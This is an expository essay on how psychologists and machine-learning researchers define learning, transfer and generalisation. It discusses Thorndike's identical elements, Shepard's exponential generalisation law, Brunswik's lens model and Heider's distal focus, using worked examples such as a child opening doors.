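# When learning in one situation counts as learning in another: defining transfer and generalisation

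## Why learning and transfer are hard to tell apart

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning in one situation has on what a person, an animal or a machine does or learns in another. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the beginning of the twentieth century, largely because schooling depends on pupils being able to use what they practise in classrooms elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers meet a similar problem when a program trained on one set of cases has to deal with others. Researchers in both fields contrast transfer with ordinary learning, which assumes that they can tell the two apart.

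No test measures learning alone, because the test situation always differs in some way from the training. Suppose a child learns one afternoon to open the kitchen door by pulling its lever down. The next morning, she opens it again when a parent asks. She then opens it with her left hand because she is holding a toy in her right, and goes on to open the bathroom door and finally a drawer. Most people would call the first success learning and the last one transfer, and would hesitate over the two in between. But even the first test differs from the training, because a night has passed, the light comes from another side, and she stands a little closer to the door with her arm starting from a different height. The parent could draw the curtains and mark her place on the floor, but nobody can recreate yesterday's tiredness or take away her memory of having opened the door before.

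### The argument

Observers can only infer learning from later behaviour, and every later occasion differs in some way from the training. So every demonstration that someone has learned something also shows that something carried over from one situation to another.

The first step rests on an old distinction in psychology between performance and learning. The memory researcher Bjork (1999) defines performance as the speed or accuracy that an observer can see during training, and learning as a relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer. Performance can be good without lasting learning, as when a child opens the door ten times running and fails the next day. Learning can also take place without any visible change at the time, as shown by early work on animals and motor skills, which the review *Learning versus performance* (2015) credits with prompting the distinction.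 In that review, Soderstrom and Bjork therefore keep the word performance for what happens during acquisition and measure learning by long-term retention or transfer, so transfer is already part of how they detect learning.

In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (1990), Shepard and Kannappan model generalisation with a small artificial neural network. They write that we never face exactly the same situation twice, so past learning can guide action only as far as the present situation resembles the earlier one. They conclude that any theory of behaviour has to be built on principles of generalisation. Laboratory terms slightly obscure this point, because experimenters distinguish a retention test, which usually brings people back to the same task after a break, from a transfer test, which deliberately changes the task or conditions. Schmidt, Lee and colleagues, in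 *Fundamental distinctions and definitions in motor learning*, call the two tests very similar for practical purposes. Things also change between practice and a retention test, but the experimenter disregards those changes.

Learning and transfer are hard to separate even during training, before any later test. Schmidt and Young (1986) argue this in *Transfer of Movement Control in Motor Skill Learning* by asking what makes one task different from another. Throwing a ball 20 metres and throwing it 25 metres might be two tasks or two versions of one, and the same goes for skiing in bright sun and skiing under dark cloud. If a small change in distance is enough to make a new task, then a person who practises throwing exactly 30 metres never repeats a task either, because some throws fall short and others go too far. The thrower changes as well, because the mix of abilities that a task draws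 on shifts with practice. They reason that performance on any trial then depends on transfer from all earlier trials, which means that a learning curve reflects transfer too.

This conclusion is only about evidence, so it leaves open whether something in the child changed on the first afternoon, before anybody tested her. It also doesn't establish how much carries over. Something carried over from the afternoon to the morning, but a great deal or nothing at all might carry over to the drawer.

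### How authors have put it

The educational psychologists Perkins and Salomon (1992) argue in *Transfer of Learning*, an encyclopedia article, that "no absolute line can be drawn between ordinary learning and transfer". Their reason is that a person who has learned something must be able to display it later, in a situation that will differ in some way, perhaps only in the time of day or the physical setting. They think transfer becomes interesting where people would not consider it ordinary learning. For example, a student may show a point of grammar in an English test but not in everyday speech, or solve the problems at the end of a chapter but miss similar ones when they are mixed with others at the end of the course.

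*Learning and Transfer*, a chapter that the US National Research Council published in 2000, seems to make the same point: "All new learning involves transfer based on previous learning." But Perkins and Salomon's argument is about the later occasion on which somebody checks the learning, while the chapter's is about the knowledge that people bring to it. Children arrive at school already able to add and take away small numbers of things, and a teacher can build on that. Prior knowledge can also get in the way. Many physics students, when asked what forces act on a ball after it has left the thrower's hand, name the "force of the hand". Children who are used to counting struggle with fractions because 4 comes after 2, which suggests that 1/4 is larger than 1/2.

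Either claim could be true without the other. Perkins and Salomon's claim would hold even for a creature with no earlier learning, provided that someone tested it later. The Council's claim would hold even if a test could reproduce the training exactly. Taken literally, the Council's "all" is too strong, since the first act of learning has no earlier learning to draw on, but it is safe enough as a statement about schoolchildren. Only Perkins and Salomon's claim makes it hard to say where learning ends and transfer begins, because it concerns what happens after the training.

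### Two replies that fail

One reply is to accept the conclusion and call all learning transfer. Schmidt and Young come close to this. They call transfer and learning "essentially indistinguishable" and warn researchers against looking for laws of transfer separate from the laws of learning. They may well be right about the mechanisms, but using the word this way would lose a distinction we need. If a pupil produces correct sentences in a test but not in conversation, and success in either would count as transfer, the teacher needs a new word to describe the difference. Schmidt and Young themselves still define transfer as the gain or loss on one task that comes from practice on another.

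The opposite reply is to reserve "learning" for identical repetition. By that standard nobody has ever learned anything, because no two situations are identical. Even a child who opened a door yesterday and opens it again this morning would not count as having learned, because the sun is in a different position. *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* (2024), a review article on skilled activity, points out that without any carry-over, people would have to spend their waking hours continually learning and adapting to subtle variations in their circumstances. People seldom notice how much does carry over. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a chapter on training for work, explains in passing that everybody takes it for granted when someone fits an old skill to a new case, and only failure seems remarkable.

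The word "transfer" can still be used in a relative sense. Perkins and Salomon call talk of transfer "implicitly contrastive" because speakers assume learning within a certain context and ask about effects beyond it. The same success can therefore count as either learning or transfer, depending on the context the speaker has in mind. If a child taught with the kitchen door also succeeds with the bathroom door, that is transfer for a parent who set out to teach only the kitchen door, but another example of the thing taught for a parent who set out to teach doors in general.

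### Terms

A *situation* is the full set of conditions, outside and inside the learner, under which someone trains or tests a behaviour. An example is a tired child opening the kitchen door with her right hand, at four o'clock in dim light. Because the definition includes every condition, no situation ever recurs. *Learning* is a relatively permanent change in what the learner can do, which observers infer from later behaviour. If the child needed several attempts to open the door on Monday and opens it at once on Tuesday, that is evidence that she has learned.

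*Transfer* is the effect of learning in one situation on behaviour or further learning in a situation that someone counts as different. A child who has learned to open a door by pressing down its handle may then learn to open a drawer sooner than a child who never practised on the door, which is positive transfer. If she instead keeps pressing down on the drawer knob when she should pull it, the transfer is negative. This definition leaves open who decides whether the two situations are different.

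*Generalisation* means responding to new cases as one does to trained ones, as when the child pulls down the first lever handle she meets in an unfamiliar house. In machine learning, it refers to performance on cases that were absent from training. Usage varies a good deal. *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning* uses an American Psychological Association definition, in which generalisation lets people apply knowledge from one context to new, similar situations. The National Research Council's chapter defines transfer in nearly the same words, as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to new contexts. Behaviour analysts have a narrower term, stimulus generalisation, which *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* uses for cases where stimuli that physically resemble the trained ones, but are not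 identical to them, come to control the behaviour. The 2024 review classes a test as one of generalisation, not transfer, when people have had only a single problem to learn from.

In *constant training* the trainer keeps the conditions of interest the same from trial to trial, so the child practises on one door with one hand. In *varied training* the trainer deliberately changes them, so the child practises on several doors and with both hands. Both definitions cover only the conditions of interest because nobody can hold everything constant.

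A *proximal variable* lies at the learner's boundary, such as the image of the handle on the child's retina, the contraction of a muscle in her arm, or a robot's sensor reading. A *distal variable*, such as whether the latch has come free, lies in the environment, and the learner reaches it only through proximal ones. The psychologist Fritz Heider built an analysis of perception on this distinction. Behaviour has *distal focus* when it stays tied to a distal variable while the proximal variables in between change, as when the child, with both hands full, pushes the lever down with her elbow. To find out whether a behaviour has distal focus, an experimenter needs a *probe test*, which separates variables that went together in training. Moving the handle to the other side of the door, for example, would separate "reach to the right" from "reach for the handle".

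Three more terms come from machine learning. The *training distribution* is the probability of each kind of case occurring in training; for the child, it might be nine lever handles to every round knob. A case is *out of distribution* when it comes from a different distribution, such as that of a house where every door has a bolt. A *proxy goal* calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but different behaviour in some other situations. A child who has learned to make the latch click looks just like one who has learned to get the door open, as long as no door is bolted. At a bolted door, the first child is satisfied once the latch clicks and leaves with the door still shut.

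### What divides the views

Authors disagree about who or what decides which differences between two situations matter. In Schmidt and Young's throwing example, the experimenter decides, more or less arbitrarily. In the 2024 review, the activity determines which differences matter. For a student pilot learning to land, a difference in how two aircraft respond to the air is functional because the pilot has to cope with it, whereas the colour of the fuselage can be ignored. The learner's own body can matter too. Infants who refuse to reach over a risky gap while sitting, a posture they know well, will reach over the same gap while crawling, which is newer to them. An observer who looked only at the gap would have called the two situations the same.

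Researchers also disagree about whether the line between learning and transfer is a matter of degree. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between very similar contexts, from far transfer, between contexts that seem remote from each other, but Perkins and Salomon warn that these notions are intuitive and rest on no strict measure of closeness. They give the example of two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves rings of different sizes among pegs; in the other puzzle, three monsters pass crystal globes around under equivalent rules. The puzzles are almost identical in structure but have little in common on the surface, so it is unclear whether transfer between them is near or far. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blame a century of inconclusive argument over far transfer on this failure to specify how situations can differ. They propose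 nine dimensions, including time, physical place and social setting. If they are right, situations differ by degrees, but the difference can't be measured on a single scale.

How different two tasks look is a poor guide to how much learning carries over between them. In one experiment described in the National Academies' chapter on training, people bilingual in English and German said the same sentence twelve times, as fast as they could, and got down to about two seconds. They then said it in their other language and were just as fast as on the previous trial, although every mouth movement was new. Thorndike and Woodworth argued in 1901 that transfer depends on the elements two tasks share. On their account, the shared element here would have to lie in the sentence's meaning.

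A test on practised material may not show what a person has learned. The same chapter reports a study by Logan and Klapp in which people checked sums such as A + 2 = D, using ten letters and the digits 2 to 5, for twelve sessions of nearly 500 trials each. At first each extra step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to their response time, which suggests that they were counting. By the twelfth session each step added only 45 milliseconds. When the experimenters then gave them ten new letters, the added time per step rose almost to its original level. Another test with the original letters would have suggested that they had become very good at alphabet arithmetic. On Logan's account, people had mostly stored the answers to particular sums, and the small gain that carried over to the new letters came from slightly faster counting.

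## Transfer as a matter of similarity between situations

If no situation ever recurs, ordinary learning may simply be transfer to a very similar situation. On this view, every test falls on a single scale of similarity to the training, and its position determines how much carries over. For a child who has learned to open the kitchen door, opening it again the next morning is very similar to the training, and opening an unfamiliar drawer is less so. "Learning" and "transfer" would then be useful words, like "near" and "far", with no boundary between them to discover.

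### Identical elements

Many educators around 1900 believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that a demanding subject such as Latin improves a pupil's attention and learning in general. *Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) describes the work of the psychologist Edward Thorndike and his colleagues as a challenge to this doctrine. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth asked six people to judge the areas of pieces of paper by eye.

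Each person first wrote down estimates of the areas of about 125 pieces. These included 13 rectangles of almost the same shape, between 20 and 90 square centimetres, and 27 triangles, circles and irregular figures in the same size range. They could look at a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres, but could not lay the pieces on it. They then practised on rectangles of that one shape, from 10 to 100 square centimetres, looking up the true area immediately after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they repeated the first test, without corrections.

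By the end of training, everyone's average error on the practised rectangles was about 4 square centimetres or less. When retested, five of the six did better than before on rectangles of the practised shape, but only four did better on other shapes, and two got worse. One person, W., cut the average error on rectangles from 11.6 square centimetres to about 3, while the error on other shapes rose from 17 to 20. Only one person, Be., improved more on the unpractised shapes, where the error fell from 28 to 5.2. Thorndike and Woodworth explain that Be. had noticed a constant error during training and allowed for it everywhere.

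Accuracy fell sharply even on the practised rectangles when the conditions changed slightly. E.B.'s average error on the same sizes and shape rose from 0.4 at the end of training to 4.1 in the test, when nobody revealed the true area after each guess.

Thorndike and Woodworth infer that even a slight change in the material has some effect, and that the benefit of training shrinks as the material becomes less like the original, until none is left. They think the benefit runs out sooner than people had supposed. Their explanation is that practice spreads only where two abilities share *identical elements*. Thorndike later gave the example that practice in addition improves multiplication because multiplying partly consists of adding. In the area experiment, someone might judge a triangle to be about as big as a rectangle they remember as 49 square centimetres. The remembered rectangle is then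 an element that both tasks share.

The experiment was small, and no untrained group took the test twice for comparison. It also measured only immediate performance. The authors acknowledge that training might have helped people improve faster later, an effect that Bransford and Schwartz call preparation for future learning.

One of Thorndike and Woodworth's findings fits badly with the idea that transfer increases smoothly with similarity. When they compared errors on neighbouring sizes within the training series, they found sudden jumps. One person's error was 6.2 for rectangles of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for rectangles of 42, with ten judgements of each. They ruled out chance as the explanation for such jumps in four of the six series they examined, and concluded that judging 41 and judging 42 can be largely separate abilities. If transfer depended on similarity in size, whatever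 helped with one should have helped almost equally with the other.

### Judd's underwater target

The psychologist Charles Judd thought that people carry over general principles. In a study he reported in 1908, fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw small darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends at the surface, so the target isn't where it appears to be. Only one of the two groups had received a full explanation of refraction, but at first both did about equally well. The experimenters then reduced the water to four inches. The boys who had received the explanation adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

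Textbooks have often repeated this result, but Judd did not report how many boys took part, what the explanation said or what any group scored. The two groups were equal only in their teachers' opinion of how bright the boys were.

Hendrickson and Schroeder ran a similar experiment in 1941 with 90 eighth-grade boys. They used an air gun because darts often bounced off the water. A boy counted as having mastered a depth once he began a run of three hits, and the table gives the average number of shots this took.

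| Group | Six inches of water | Then two inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Explanation of refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Same, with a sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

The explanation seems to have helped, although only the difference between the first and last groups at two inches had much statistical support. But it helped from the beginning, and the boys who had heard nothing about refraction improved by as many shots as the others when the depth changed. This supports Judd less strongly than his own account does, because the theory seems to have made the whole task easier without adding much to transfer.

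All the boys in each experiment faced the same water and the same change of depth. If an explanation can alter how much learning carries over, similarity must depend on what the learner knows as well as on the two situations. Thorndike could accept this, since he counted ideas of method and general principles among the most important identical elements. But then nobody can count the shared elements by inspecting the tasks. Thorndike defined identical elements as mental processes with the same "cell action in the brain", and conceded that it is often impossible to tell which features of two abilities are identical in this way.

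### Generalisation gradients and Shepard's law

Animal experiments allow finer measurement, because an experimenter can change one physical quantity in small steps. In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck a key lit by a single wavelength of light, such as 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Food came at unpredictable intervals, and birds trained this way keep pecking for a long time after the food stops. Guttman and Kalish could therefore show each bird many wavelengths in random order, without food, and count the pecks. The birds pecked fastest at the trained wavelength and more slowly the further the light was from it. A graph of pecking rate against wavelength is shaped like a hill, and psychologists call this curve a *generalisation gradient*.

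A gradient measured in nanometres has no general shape, since equal steps in wavelength need not be equal steps to a pigeon. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, therefore replaced physical distance with distance in a *psychological space*, a map on which stimuli lie closer together the more readily a response to one generalises to the other. He found that on such maps the probability of generalisation falls off in close to the same way for many kinds of stimuli:

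g(d) = exp(−kd)

Here d is the distance between the trained stimulus and the new one, and k is a positive number that sets how steeply the curve falls. When stimuli differ in two ways, Shepard uses one of two rules for d. If people perceive the differences separately, as with size and tilt, d is their sum, so differences of 3 and 4 units give a distance of 7. If the differences blend together, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour, d is the straight-line distance, which is 5 for the same two differences.

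The law can also be derived. Suppose a child bites into a plum and finds it sweet. Plums vary along a colour scale, and those within some unknown stretch of it are sweet. Shepard calls such a stretch a *consequential region*. The child knows only that it includes this plum. A second plum will be sweet if the same stretch covers both. If the stretch is s units long, its starting point can fall anywhere in a range of s units and the stretch will still cover the first plum. It will also cover a second plum d units away for only s − d units of that range, or for none of it if s is less than d. If all positions were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the second plum is sweet is therefore the average of s − d, counting negative values as zero, divided by the average of s.

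Suppose the stretch might be 2, 4 or 6 units long, and the child had no reason to favour any length. For a plum 1 unit away, the values of s − d are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. The three lengths add up to 12, so the chance of sweetness is 9/12, or 75%. The same calculation, with negative values counted as zero, gives 50% at 2 units, 17% at 4 and zero at 6.

These figures fall roughly exponentially. Shepard and Kannappan explain that this result depends remarkably little on which sizes the learner thinks likely, and that the curve is exactly exponential for the distribution of sizes that assumes least (the one with maximum entropy). In the plum example, if the child knows only that the average length is 4, k is 1/4, and the chances at 1, 2 and 4 units are 78%, 61% and 37%.

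This is the best argument for putting learning and transfer on one scale. Perfect repetition would mean a d of zero, which never occurs, and each further unit of d multiplies the chance by 0.78. The curve has no bend that could mark the end of learning. Someone could reserve the word "learning" for cases above 50%, which would put the line at 2.8 units, but could just as well choose 90%, which would put it at 0.4.

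Thorndike's identical elements can even produce a curve like Shepard's. Gluck (1991), in *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, describes a simple learning network that represents each stimulus by its features and by every pair of them. A stimulus with six features therefore has 21 elements, 6 single features and 15 pairs. It shares 15 of these with a stimulus that differs in one feature, 10 with one that differs in two, 6 with one that differs in three, and 3 with one that differs in four. The number of shared elements falls by less at each step, much as generalisation does in Shepard's curve. The two theories may therefore be more alike than they look.

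The exponential curve also appears without a trained response. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez reports an experiment in which people made up names for unfamiliar objects. The probability that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

### Where the curve does not fit

Shepard's derivation assumes that a learner has met one stimulus with one consequence, and that things with the same consequence lie together. In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, Shepard (2001) defends the second assumption as a general fact about nature: objects of one kind, such as edible or poisonous ones, usually form a connected region in the space of possible objects. If so, evolution would favour animals that generalise accordingly. But an edible mushroom may look almost exactly like a deadly one. In simulations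 by Shepard and Kannappan, a network took longer to learn to respond to five stimuli out of twenty when the five were scattered among the others than when they were neighbours.

Once a learner has encountered both rewarded and unrewarded stimuli, the gradient can take other shapes, and *Is Generalization General?* (2026) distinguishes two main ones. A hill around the trained stimulus usually indicates generalisation by similarity. A curve that keeps rising beyond the trained stimulus suggests that the learner has picked up a rule or relation, such as "the brighter, the better".

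In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of a certain length responded more strongly to a panel twice as long than to the training panel. Distance from the training stimulus, d, cannot explain this, because the predicted response g(d) is highest when d is zero. Kenneth Spence had tried to explain some preferences for untrained stimuli by combining gradients from rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. Either way, a single measure of closeness to the training is not enough.

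Similarity can also make learning harder. People who have learned to answer the nonsense syllable "req" with "kiv" find it easier to learn "kiv" as the answer to the similar syllable "reb", but harder to learn "vor" as a new answer to "req". Charles Osgood pointed out in 1949 that the textbook rule that more similarity means more interference leads to a paradox. Practising the same thing again involves the greatest similarity, so it ought to produce the greatest interference, yet it is how people ordinarily learn. Part of his solution was to treat the similarity of the stimuli separately from that of the responses. A defender of the single scale can accept this by saying that distance predicts how strongly the old response will return, and that whether this helps depends on what the new situation requires.

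### Near transfer, far transfer and rarity

Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions to try to specify in advance how far apart two situations are. Three concern what the learner carries over, and six concern how the context changes. The dimensions classify Thorndike and Woodworth's test with new shapes as follows.

| Dimension | What can vary | The test with new shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A specific procedure or a general principle | Procedure: judging area by eye |
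| Change in performance | Speed, accuracy or approach | Accuracy |
| Memory demands | Carrying out a skill on request, or also having to recall it and see that it applies | On request |
| Knowledge domain | Related or remote subjects | Near |
| Physical context | Same room or a different kind of place | No change reported |
| Time | Same session or years later | Interval not given |
| Functional context | Same or different purpose, such as study and play | Near |
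| Social context | Alone or with others | Near |
| Modality | Same or different format, such as writing and handiwork | Near |

This was near transfer on every dimension we can judge from the report, but two of the six people got worse. The shape of the paper and the missing corrections seem to have been the changes that mattered, and the scheme has no dimension for either. It helps describe how studies differ, but a study that is near on all six dimensions of context can still differ in a way that affects transfer.

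In *Transfer on Trial* (1993), the psychologist Douglas Detterman concluded from such research that transfer is rare, that most studies fail to find it, and that its likelihood depends directly on how similar the two situations are. As Bransford and Schwartz quote him, he defined transfer as "the degree to which a behavior will be repeated in a new situation".

Taken literally, Detterman's definition makes transfer common, since every situation is new. He must mean situations that differ considerably from earlier ones, but then the claim that transfer is rare means little unless it specifies how different they are. With k at 1/4, a response has a 78% chance of carrying over to a situation 1 unit away but only a 5% chance at 12 units. Researchers who tested only at 12 units would report that transfer hardly ever happens, while others who tested at 1 unit would usually find it, even if both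 studied the same learner.

### Does a gradient show that learning has spread?

In 1946 Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade argued that an animal responds to a new stimulus because it fails to distinguish that stimulus from the trained one, or has never learned to attend to the difference. They rejected Ivan Pavlov's explanation of generalisation, in which a wave of excitation travels across the brain from the point the trained stimulus excites. On their account, generalisation gradients do not show learning spreading from one stimulus to others.

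An animal's ability to tell two situations apart may provide a natural line between learning and transfer. If a pigeon trained to peck at a 550-nanometre light can't distinguish it from a 552-nanometre light, the two are the same to the pigeon, and pecking at the second would count as ordinary learning. Transfer would begin where the bird can detect a difference and responds anyway.

Guttman and Kalish designed their experiment partly to test this idea. Pigeons discriminate colours better in some parts of the spectrum than in others, so gradients caused by confusion should be steeper where the birds discriminate better. Guttman and Kalish trained different groups at different wavelengths and found no such relation. Other evidence favours Lashley and Wade. In 1960 Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison trained pigeons with a tone that was always on. These birds later pecked about equally at all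 pitches, so merely hearing a tone during training was not enough to produce a peak. Birds that had received food during the tone but not during silence pecked most at the trained pitch.

The slope of a gradient is ambiguous, because a shallow slope may mean that a dog can't tell two odours apart, or that it can but treats them as the same kind of thing. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* takes a steeper slope to mean better discrimination, as many researchers do. *Chapter 7*, a textbook chapter on attention and categorisation, points out that the test itself can also steepen the gradient, because animals may learn during it that the new stimuli bring no reward.

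Shepard's theory avoids this problem by treating generalisation as an inference. The child can see that the second plum is darker and still expects it to be sweet. Failures of discrimination play a smaller part in this account. Shepard (1986), in *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*, acknowledged that careful experiments by Robert Nosofsky appeared to contradict the exponential curve. Noise in perception may explain the discrepancy, since adding noise to an exponential gradient gives it the rounded top of a bell curve, according to *Is Generalization General?*. Lashley and Wade could then be right about the region very close to the trained stimulus, where the learner does confuse things, even if they are wrong about the rest of the curve.

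### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic objection in 1972. Any two things are alike in countless ways and differ in countless others, so calling them similar is almost meaningless unless one specifies in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may sort the bags by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. A paper triangle and a paper rectangle may likewise have the same area but different outlines, and there is no answer to how similar they are overall.

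Explaining transfer by a single scale of similarity risks circularity. Suppose a skill carries over from one task to another, and a psychologist says this happened because the tasks are similar. If the only evidence for their similarity is that the skill carried over, the explanation is empty. If the skill had not carried over, the psychologist could have said that the tasks were not similar, so no result could count against the theory.

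Shepard's law is a discovery about learners, although it looks especially open to the charge of circularity because he works out the distances on his maps from data on generalisation. He assumes only that generalisation decreases with distance, without specifying the shape of the decrease. The data also constrain the map heavily. Ten stimuli form 45 pairs, each with its own probability of generalisation, but placing ten stimuli along a line takes only nine distances, so most sets of 45 probabilities would not fit any such line. Shepard's points do fit, and the curve comes out exponential each time.

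To predict transfer to a new case, a researcher has to measure similarity independently of that transfer. One could ask one group of people to rate how alike the tasks are and then train a different group, or measure how one response generalises and use that to predict how another will. Either method can test whether similarity predicts transfer, because its prediction could be wrong. Thorndike and Woodworth's rectangles of 41 and 42 square centimetres show that the obvious physical measure of similarity can fail badly.

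One can also define distance without using behaviour, as the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of one item into a description of the other. A version of Shepard's law can be proved for this distance. But somebody still has to choose what the descriptions include, so Goodman's question about respects remains. If they leave out the colour of the plums, the distance will not reflect differences in colour.

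Learning can also change the distances between situations. In one simulation, Shepard and Kannappan trained a network on ten responses in turn, all with the same boundary between rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. They then taught it a new response to just one stimulus. Generalisation of the new response dropped sharply at the old boundary, although the latest training had not marked one. The earlier training had moved stimuli on opposite sides of the boundary further apart. A map of similarities drawn up before training may therefore be wrong afterwards, and two learners with different histories may need different maps of the same situations.

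## What is learned as what stays constant across situations

Goodman's objection was that things are similar only in some respect. One way to find the respect that matters is to watch what the learner does as conditions change. If a child pulls down every lever handle, whatever its colour or height, colour and height make no difference to what she has learned. On this view, an observer should describe a learned behaviour by the variable it continues to depend on while other things change. An unfamiliar door with a lever is one more case of what the child has already learned. Transfer occurs when learning affects behaviour outside that description, for instance if her practice on levers helps her with a drawer.

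### Finding out what a behaviour follows

The American psychologist Edwin Holt proposed this idea in *The Freudian Wish* (1915). Heider (1939), in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories*, quotes his example of a man walking past a window. Holt corrects this description to say that the man is walking to the theatre. If somebody bricked up the window, he would keep going, but if the play moved to another theatre, he would change course. Holt tells the observer to look for the object or situation "of which his behavior is a constant function". He means that the relation between that object or situation and the behaviour stays the same, whereas in mathematics a constant function is one whose value never changes. The man may turn left or right depending on where he starts, but he always heads towards the theatre.

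This method doesn't always favour distant things. Holt says a river flows towards the next lower piece of ground, not towards the sea, because the shape of the ground fixes its course. Leonard Hobhouse, whom Heider also quotes, imagined a visitor from another planet watching a stone roll downhill and a man run to catch a train. The man goes round an obstacle that would stop the stone. After many such comparisons, the visitor would conclude that the stone's movements depend on the forces acting on it at each moment, while the man's depend on a result he hasn't yet reached.

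Heider reduces the procedure to a particle moving in a straight line to the right. Point M is 10 centimetres ahead of it and point N is 10 centimetres behind. A long line crosses its path at right angles at M. The particle may be moving towards M, away from N or straight towards the line, and watching it repeat the same journey would not show which. Heider's solution is to start it from somewhere else. An observer could lift it 5 centimetres and let go. If it was moving towards M, it will now travel to the right and downwards, at an angle of about 27 degrees. If it was moving away from N, it will travel to the right and upwards at the same angle, and if it was moving towards the line, it will go straight to the right.

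Even then, a particle that always moves to the right would behave the same way, and the observer would have to tilt the line to rule this out. A probe test separates only descriptions that predict different results, and Heider thinks the number of possible descriptions is infinite. For example, Holt's man may be going to the theatre, or to a friend who works there. Sometimes no test separates two descriptions, as when physicists describe the same gas as a whole and as a collection of molecules.

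### Hidden objects in stimulus-response theories

Many psychologists of the 1930s wanted to describe learning entirely by proximal variables, as connections between stimuli at the sense organs and contractions of muscles. This was reasonable, because distant objects can affect an animal only through its senses, and the animal can affect them only by moving. Heider argues that these psychologists nevertheless relied on distal variables in their theories, often without noticing.

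B. F. Skinner openly defines a response by its effect. A rat can press a lever in what he calls an "indefinite and very large" number of distinguishable ways, so he counts any act that produces the required movement of the lever. When he counts presses like this, their rate changes lawfully. As Heider points out, "pressing the lever" describes the behaviour by what happens to an object in the cage.

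Clark Hull's theory also depends on a distal variable, but less obviously. A rat that knows several routes to the same food can often switch between them, although they require different movements. Hull thought that a fragment of the final response, such as a slight chewing movement, occurs early on every route and links the routes. This explanation is proximal only if we can recognise the final response from the rat's muscles alone. But a rat eats in much the same way in the left-hand corner as in the right, so its jaw movements cannot show which routes lead to the same food. Heider concludes that Hull actually treats two responses as the same because they occur at the same place.

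Skinner's own results count against one possible defence of these theories, that "lever press" is just a convenient name that need not explain anything. On this view it covers many separate habits, as "headache remedy" covers drugs that work through different chemistry. But Skinner found that the rate of pressing changed so uniformly that he ruled out "a group of separate reflexes" and treated pressing the lever as a single unit.

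A better defence appeals to selection. An animal tries many movements, reward strengthens the ones that happen to work, and eventually its behaviour fits the objects around it, without the animal having to respond to objects as such. But selection directly explains only movements that reward has already strengthened. It has more trouble explaining a movement that works the first time an animal makes it in a given situation. Heider mentions a possible answer, that habits extend beyond the cases that shaped them. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why habits should extend to movements that have the same effect on objects rather than to movements that use the same muscles.

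### Uncertain cues and the lens model

The psychologists Edward Tolman and Egon Brunswik offered an alternative in *The Organism and the Causal Texture of the Environment* (1935). In their account, the cues an animal perceives only probably indicate distant objects, and the means available to it only probably lead to its goals. A dark patch on the ground may be a hole or a shadow, and a path that usually leads to water may be blocked. Cues range from reliable to misleading, so the animal has to learn how far to trust each one in its own surroundings.

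Brunswik later compared this arrangement to a convex lens, which gathers rays that have spread out from one point and brings them together at another. An object likewise produces many cues, which a person combines into one judgement. In action, many different movements can lead to one result. Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik's original lens model*, stresses that cues are interchangeable with one another, as are movements, so one can take over when another is missing. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, give the example of a judge predicting whether a defendant released on bail will abscond. If the file has no information on the defendant's ties to the community, the judge may use the defendant's age instead.

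Brunswik measured two kinds of validity with correlations, which are 1 when two quantities rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relation. The *ecological validity* of a cue is its correlation with the distal variable. The *functional validity* of a person's judgements, also called achievement, is their correlation with that same variable. Functional validity can be high even when every cue is poor. Suppose each of three cues is right 70% of the time about which of two trees is nearer, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 34% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44%, so someone who goes with the majority will be right 78% of the time.

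Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reports Stanford Seidner's early estimates of how closely several cues correlate with real distance. Seidner compared randomly chosen places in magazine photographs. The correlation was about .6 for height in the picture, about .4 for the number of things lying between two places, and about .2 for brightness. These figures come from only 12 pictures, but they show how weak a useful cue may be.

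The lens model explains why a learner's behaviour can look orderly when described in terms of objects but chaotic when described in terms of stimuli and muscles. If a person judges distance by height in the picture at one moment and by overlap at the next, no single cue will predict her judgements well, but the object's actual distance will.

### Judging size in daily life

Brunswik's main evidence comes from the perception of size. An object's image on the retina shrinks with distance, so a one-metre post at 10 metres produces an image as tall as a two-metre post does at 20 metres. Anyone who judges both heights correctly must be taking distance into account.

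In the early 1940s, an experimenter in Berkeley followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks, stopping her at random intervals. Each time, she estimated whichever length was most conspicuous to her at that moment, and the experimenter then measured it. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, imagine her on campus, pointing to a second-floor window and guessing three and a half feet. Brunswik called this approach *representative design*. He objected that psychologists sample people carefully but generalise freely from a handful of situations they have chosen themselves.

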